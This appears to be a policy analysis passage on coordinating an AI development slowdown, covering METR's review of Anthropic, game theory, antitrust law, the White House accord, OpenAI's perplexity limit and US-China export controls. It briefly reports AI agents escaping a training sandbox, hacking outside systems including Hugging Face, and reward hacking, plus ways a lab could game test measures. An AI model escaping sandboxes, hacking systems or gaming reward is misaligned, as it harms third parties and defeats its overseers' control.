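METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This is probably the best evidence so far that deep access is worthwhile, because a reader of the public report alone could not have known how uncertain Anthropic was. But the review was much less useful as an early warning because METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old speed, by then it had made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

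METR also couldn't make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. It has had some influence over what the company writes, but persuading a company to correct a report is much easier than persuading it to delay a model. In May, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the report as written and one that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make, and listed how the two reviews differed.

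Outsiders still don't have access to much of the information they would need to judge these disputes. They can't see the full private version of Anthropic's August report or most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November. Findings from OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce were also unavailable in early December because the pilots were still under way.

Anthropic could make its 14-day wait easy to check by letting METR publish, for each new frontier model, the date the wait began and the date staff first used the model to help improve another. Competitors would learn much less from those dates than from the evidence Anthropic asked METR to remove.

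## Can companies and governments agree to slow down?

A company that can prove it has slowed down gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. Amodei's plan relies on this first among AI companies in democracies, and then between the US and China. In both cases, everyone might be better off if all sides slowed down, but each side might do even better by continuing while the others slowed down.

### Why one company loses by slowing down alone

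Alder and Birch are two invented companies that can each race or slow down. The table gives their results in points, which combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster. Alder's points come first in each pair.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch slows down, Alder gets 5 points by racing and 4 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Alder therefore races, whatever it expects Birch to do. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

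A law can change the result by fining companies that race. If inspectors catch every violation, any fine above 2 points makes slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does. If they miss some, the fine has to be larger. Inspectors would need to catch more than two-thirds of violations with a fine of 3 points, but only about a fifth with a fine of 10.

The fines would have to be very large. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A fine that would ruin an ordinary business might not change either company's plans.

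Verification can help even without a law, because companies choose repeatedly whether to slow down. Suppose the table shows the points for one month, and each company promises to slow down for as long as the other does. If both keep the promise, Alder earns 48 points over a year. If Alder cheats and Birch finds out after a month, both companies race from then on, and Alder earns only 27. If Alder can hide its cheating for nine months, it earns 51, which is more than it would earn by keeping its promise. With these numbers, evaluators would have to expose cheating in less than eight months to deter it.

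This reasoning fails if a company could win for good by racing secretly for a few months. A company that expected to automate AI research before anyone noticed might not care how its rivals responded afterwards.

However, the table may understate companies' willingness to slow down. Suppose Alder thinks racing is so dangerous that it would get only 3 points by racing while Birch waits. Alder will then prefer to slow down whenever it is confident that Birch will too. In that case, the companies would need reassurance about each other's plans more than they would need fines, and embedded evaluators could provide that reassurance.

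Some evidence supports this more hopeful version. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run. Companies that cared only about getting ahead would probably have done neither. But both steps were modest, as one would expect from companies that want to slow down but can't do much of it alone without falling behind.

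Amodei also hopes that a careful company can get its rivals to follow its example, in what he calls a race to the top. In November, he acknowledged that a company has more influence when it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has to keep moving quickly to stay in a position where others might copy its caution.

### What antitrust law forbids

An agreement between Alder and Birch might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious violations, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. In most other cases, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A promise to delay better products would be hard to defend under that test.

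A fairly close precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit against the big American car makers, which alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled, so the case did not establish whether such an agreement was illegal. An agreement among AI companies would also differ because it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that protects it.

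That difference may not matter much in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to an argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Anyone who wanted an exception on those grounds would have to ask Congress.

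AI companies can still cooperate on a good deal of safety work. Industries often write joint safety standards, and agreeing on how to test a model for hacking ability would probably be lawful if the process were fair. Agreeing not to train a better model before June would be much riskier legally, and discussions about testing can easily turn into discussions about when to train new models.

This is why Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. How much it would protect the companies depends on its form. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue, and private parties who win can collect triple damages.

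Congress could pass a stronger exemption. The Defense Production Act also gives the president some power to sponsor voluntary agreements whose participants get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is unclear whether the act could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly, since it exists mainly to help the country produce what it needs.

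A waiver for discussions would also let Alder and Birch share what they know about dangerous models, but they would still need permission for the hardest part, which is putting a joint limit into effect. This makes Amodei's preference for regulation easier to understand. US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition, and a company that obeys a legal limit on how fast it develops AI doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.

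Constantin explained that the European Commission has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wanted, because the EU abolished its system of individual exemptions in 2004. Before then, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption from competition law. Now they have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception, and they bear the risk of being wrong.

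An agreement to slow down would have difficulty meeting the conditions for the exception. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Companies could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits consumers, but they would also have to argue that limiting technical progress promotes it. The Commission's soft safe harbour for standards that competitors set together covers only sustainability standards. A US waiver would not exempt companies from EU competition law, which can apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect European customers.

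### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

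1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

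The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They could later use these meetings to negotiate a slowdown, but the commitments webindia123 describes don't include a slowdown, so Huang could sign them despite having spoken against slowing down.

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step but is weaker, because a company can hire an independent auditor without giving the auditor access close to an employee's. The fourth may be more useful than it sounds, because a board committee that heard directly from safety staff would make warnings harder to ignore if its members were willing to challenge the executives. According to a New York Times report that Basu described, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

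Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A public promise can have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But a company that followed all four layers could develop AI as fast as it liked.

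Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks treated it more as an achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Both descriptions are fair. The accord gave companies a common list of safety practices, and OpenAI later cited it when it brought in outside evaluators. But it makes racing only slightly less attractive in the table, because a company that races risks nothing worse than embarrassment unless it also breaks one of the promises about controls.

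### A shared limit on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed something closer to an actual limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out a series of rising limits on superintelligence. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

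They suggested measuring perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity expresses the same information as pretraining loss on a different scale, and a lower value means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next piece of text is roughly as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely options.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, so a very large change in what models can do appears as a fairly small change in loss.

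For the same reason, a limit would have to be precise. At the pace METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.01 in a little over three weeks. If two companies' measurements differed by 0.03 for technical reasons, one could gain more than two months on the other while both kept to the agreed limit.

Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. In his version, each company could adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Companies may face less legal risk if each adopts a public limit separately than if they sign an agreement, but a court might still infer an agreement if they had publicly urged one another to hold back.

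The proposal has some advantages over a limit on computing power. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Tenobrus of METR thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half as many chips, a limit on chips allows them to train a better one, but a limit on perplexity would still apply.

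Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss had serious drawbacks.

A perplexity limit doesn't account for what models learn after pretraining, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

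Kaplan also thought that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The reward hacking at OpenAI that summer gives this concern some support. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow AI progress while making it less safe.

Finally, companies could game the measure. A company close to the limit would want its model to do badly on the test. It might leave some of its best code out of pretraining and use it at a later stage, or choose an unusually unpredictable sample of text for the test. Outsiders could not easily detect this because each company currently measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considered the companies' scales incomparable for the same reason.

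Some of these problems look solvable. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on a secret sample of text, using a score that doesn't depend on how each model divides text into pieces. Companies could also combine a limit on loss with a limit on the fully trained model's capabilities. That would bring back the problem of companies underreporting capabilities, but cheating on two quite different measures is harder than cheating on one.

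The agreement itself has larger gaps. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Kaplan's post did include embedded evaluators as a possible check. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki said that "we must establish a stopping point", but that point has no number yet, so it can't constrain any company.

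The exchange is encouraging in a smaller way. When OpenAI published its loss record, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, and Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind. Each company gave up some commercially useful information without a law or formal agreement. Slowing down would be a much larger sacrifice, but similar reciprocity could work if each company took small steps and waited for the other to match them.

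### The "toughest dilemma"

If Alder and Birch are both American, Congress can change their choices by passing a law. Nobody can do that for the US and China, so any agreement between them would depend on what each gains and how quickly each could catch the other cheating.

Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" because a slowdown that makes AI safer could also end the US lead. His answer was to pair talks with export controls that would widen the lead. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That is compatible with his view a week earlier that a pause was infeasible, if he would accept such a freeze but doesn't expect one.

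In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the US couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard pointed out that AI-driven drones, Amodei's example, also require minerals, factories and trained engineers, and that a country with the second-best model and many more drones might well win.

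This is a good objection to treating the lead as a single number. China might have better robots while the US has better software, and an American company's model might be the best for only a month. The objection is less convincing if AI can soon speed up weapons design, manufacturing and AI research all at once, because a lead in models could turn into a lead in the other areas. Amodei expects something like this, while Bauschard wanted him to explain how it would happen.

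Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he seems to assume that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is not quite fair, since Amodei first mentions the risk that Chinese projects will fail to align their models, and only then discusses what they could do if they succeed. But if misaligned AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, each government should worry about the other's accidents as well as its success, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

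### How much time the lead can buy

Trump estimated in September that the US led China by about a year. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. That estimate is now almost a year old and is based on models that outsiders could test. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger. It may also have grown if Chinese companies have not sped up as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

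The extra time US companies could gain within this lead depends on the size of the lead and how fast China moves in the meantime. The table assumes US companies work at half their normal speed until the lead is gone.

| China's speed compared with normal | Extra time from a 6-month lead | Extra time from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 10 months | 20 months |
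| 60% | 30 months | 60 months |

The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for looks achievable with a 12-month lead over China if export controls have a moderate effect. If the lead is 6 months, the controls would have to slow China a great deal.

The table mostly supports Lifland, who thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary. It shows a gain of five years only if the lead starts at 12 months and China is kept at 60% of its normal speed for a decade. Controls that strict seem unlikely to last that long, because Chinese companies would have plenty of time to make better chips of their own.

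So export controls could plausibly provide the time Amodei asked for, but probably not the time Lifland thinks is necessary. Someone who agrees with Lifland about how hard alignment is has a strong reason to want a deal with China, even one that would reduce the US advantage.

### A hotline and a tighter chip rule

During President Xi's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei applauded in a footnote to his November essay.

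A hotline between the US and Chinese governments could help a lot in an emergency. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. An American official could have called to explain what had happened and how to shut the agents out. But OpenAI did not know for several days that its own agents were responsible, so no official could have given that explanation until then.

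The hotline doesn't limit either country's AI development. It belongs with the informal norms that Amodei hoped to change. But it could make a stronger agreement easier to reach, because governments that regularly exchange accurate reports about accidents will have more reason to believe each other about other things.

Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them, and in September Amodei asked for a crackdown on this kind of remote access. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

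The rule may have a large effect on some companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed, and US companies could also halve their speed without losing any of their lead over it. But other Chinese companies may have more chips at home. Congress was considering still stricter controls in early December as part of its annual defence bill.

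China's public response to Amodei's essay was mostly hostile. Stan reported that Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, and the title of a commentary in 观察者网 complained that Americans dragged China into the argument whether or not they wanted to slow AI down. The hostility is unsurprising, since Amodei proposed both an agreement with China and measures to keep it behind. But governments often reject a proposal in public before they negotiate, so the response is weak evidence of what China would accept.

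### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

Amodei argued that controls give democracies leverage. A longer lead also makes it safer for the US to sign an agreement. If China cheats and the US notices after three months, the US can recover more easily with a 12-month lead than with a 4-month lead. Verification is unlikely to be perfect, but a longer lead could let the US accept an agreement anyway.

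But leverage only works if China can gain something by agreeing. In his November summary of the plan, Amodei wanted the US to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give its leaders no reason to sign. The US could offer to relax them, which would shorten its lead, or promise not to tighten them further. The second offer would preserve more of the lead, and the November rule shows that the US still had ways to tighten them.

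Export controls can also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors who want to know how fast a country is developing AI will probably start by counting its chips. There are records of how many chips Chinese companies buy legally from Nvidia, but the US knows less about the chips they smuggle or make themselves. Selling a limited number of chips on condition that inspectors can track them might help verification more than a ban would, though it would also help Chinese developers.

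The most serious danger is that a growing US lead might frighten China into acting. Bauschard wrote that a large lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. An attack on Taiwan would also threaten the US lead, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

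Two parts of Amodei's plan affect this danger in opposite ways. Export controls would widen the US lead and might make China more afraid of falling permanently behind. A slowdown would delay the point at which the lead became decisive, which might calm that fear, but only if China could see that the slowdown was happening. The US therefore has a reason to let Chinese officials see some of the evidence from evaluators inside American companies, even before China offers anything in return.

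Lifland and his colleagues want to begin with a pause, which would be a believable signal because the US would give up so much. A smaller version might test China's response with much less risk to the US lead. For instance, the US could require its companies to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, let outsiders publish the dates, and invite China to do the same.

The US was already restricting chip sales when the two governments agreed on the hotline that autumn, which suggests that export controls don't prevent every kind of cooperation. But a hotline requires little of either country, and neither gains much by cheating on it. A speed limit on AI research would require much more of China. Export controls probably make such a limit harder for China to accept if they look permanent, and easier if its leaders believe that signing would prevent tighter ones.
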